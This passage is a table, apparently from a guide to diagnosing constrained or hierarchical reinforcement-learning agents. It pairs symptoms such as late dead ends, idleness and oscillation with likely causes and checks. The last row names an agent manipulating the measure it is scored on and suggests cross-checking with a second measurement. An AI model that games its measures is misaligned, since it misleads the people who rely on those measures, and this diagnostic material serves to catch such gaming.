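|---|---|---|
| Late dead end | An earlier subgoal used too much of a shared limit or ended in a state with no safe way on | The least cost of finishing from each earlier handover |
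| Repeated replanning | The lower level can't reach the subgoals, or the plan leaves too little margin | Success rate for each subgoal, and what remains of each limit at each replan |
| Undone work | The subgoals are in the wrong order, or the designer left out a protected condition | Which conditions each subgoal makes false |
| Idleness | The cost penalty is too high, no plan fits the limits, or the reward leads into a dead end | Whether a feasible plan exists, then whether the agent moves under a looser limit |
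| Oscillation during a run | The agent switches controllers or weights too often | Time between switches, compared with the dwell time |
| Oscillation during training | The Lagrange multiplier overshoots | The multiplier and the cost over time |
| One measure rises as others fall | A weighted sum lets one objective outweigh the rest, or the agent is manipulating the measure | Each objective and cost separately, and a second way of measuring the one that rose |
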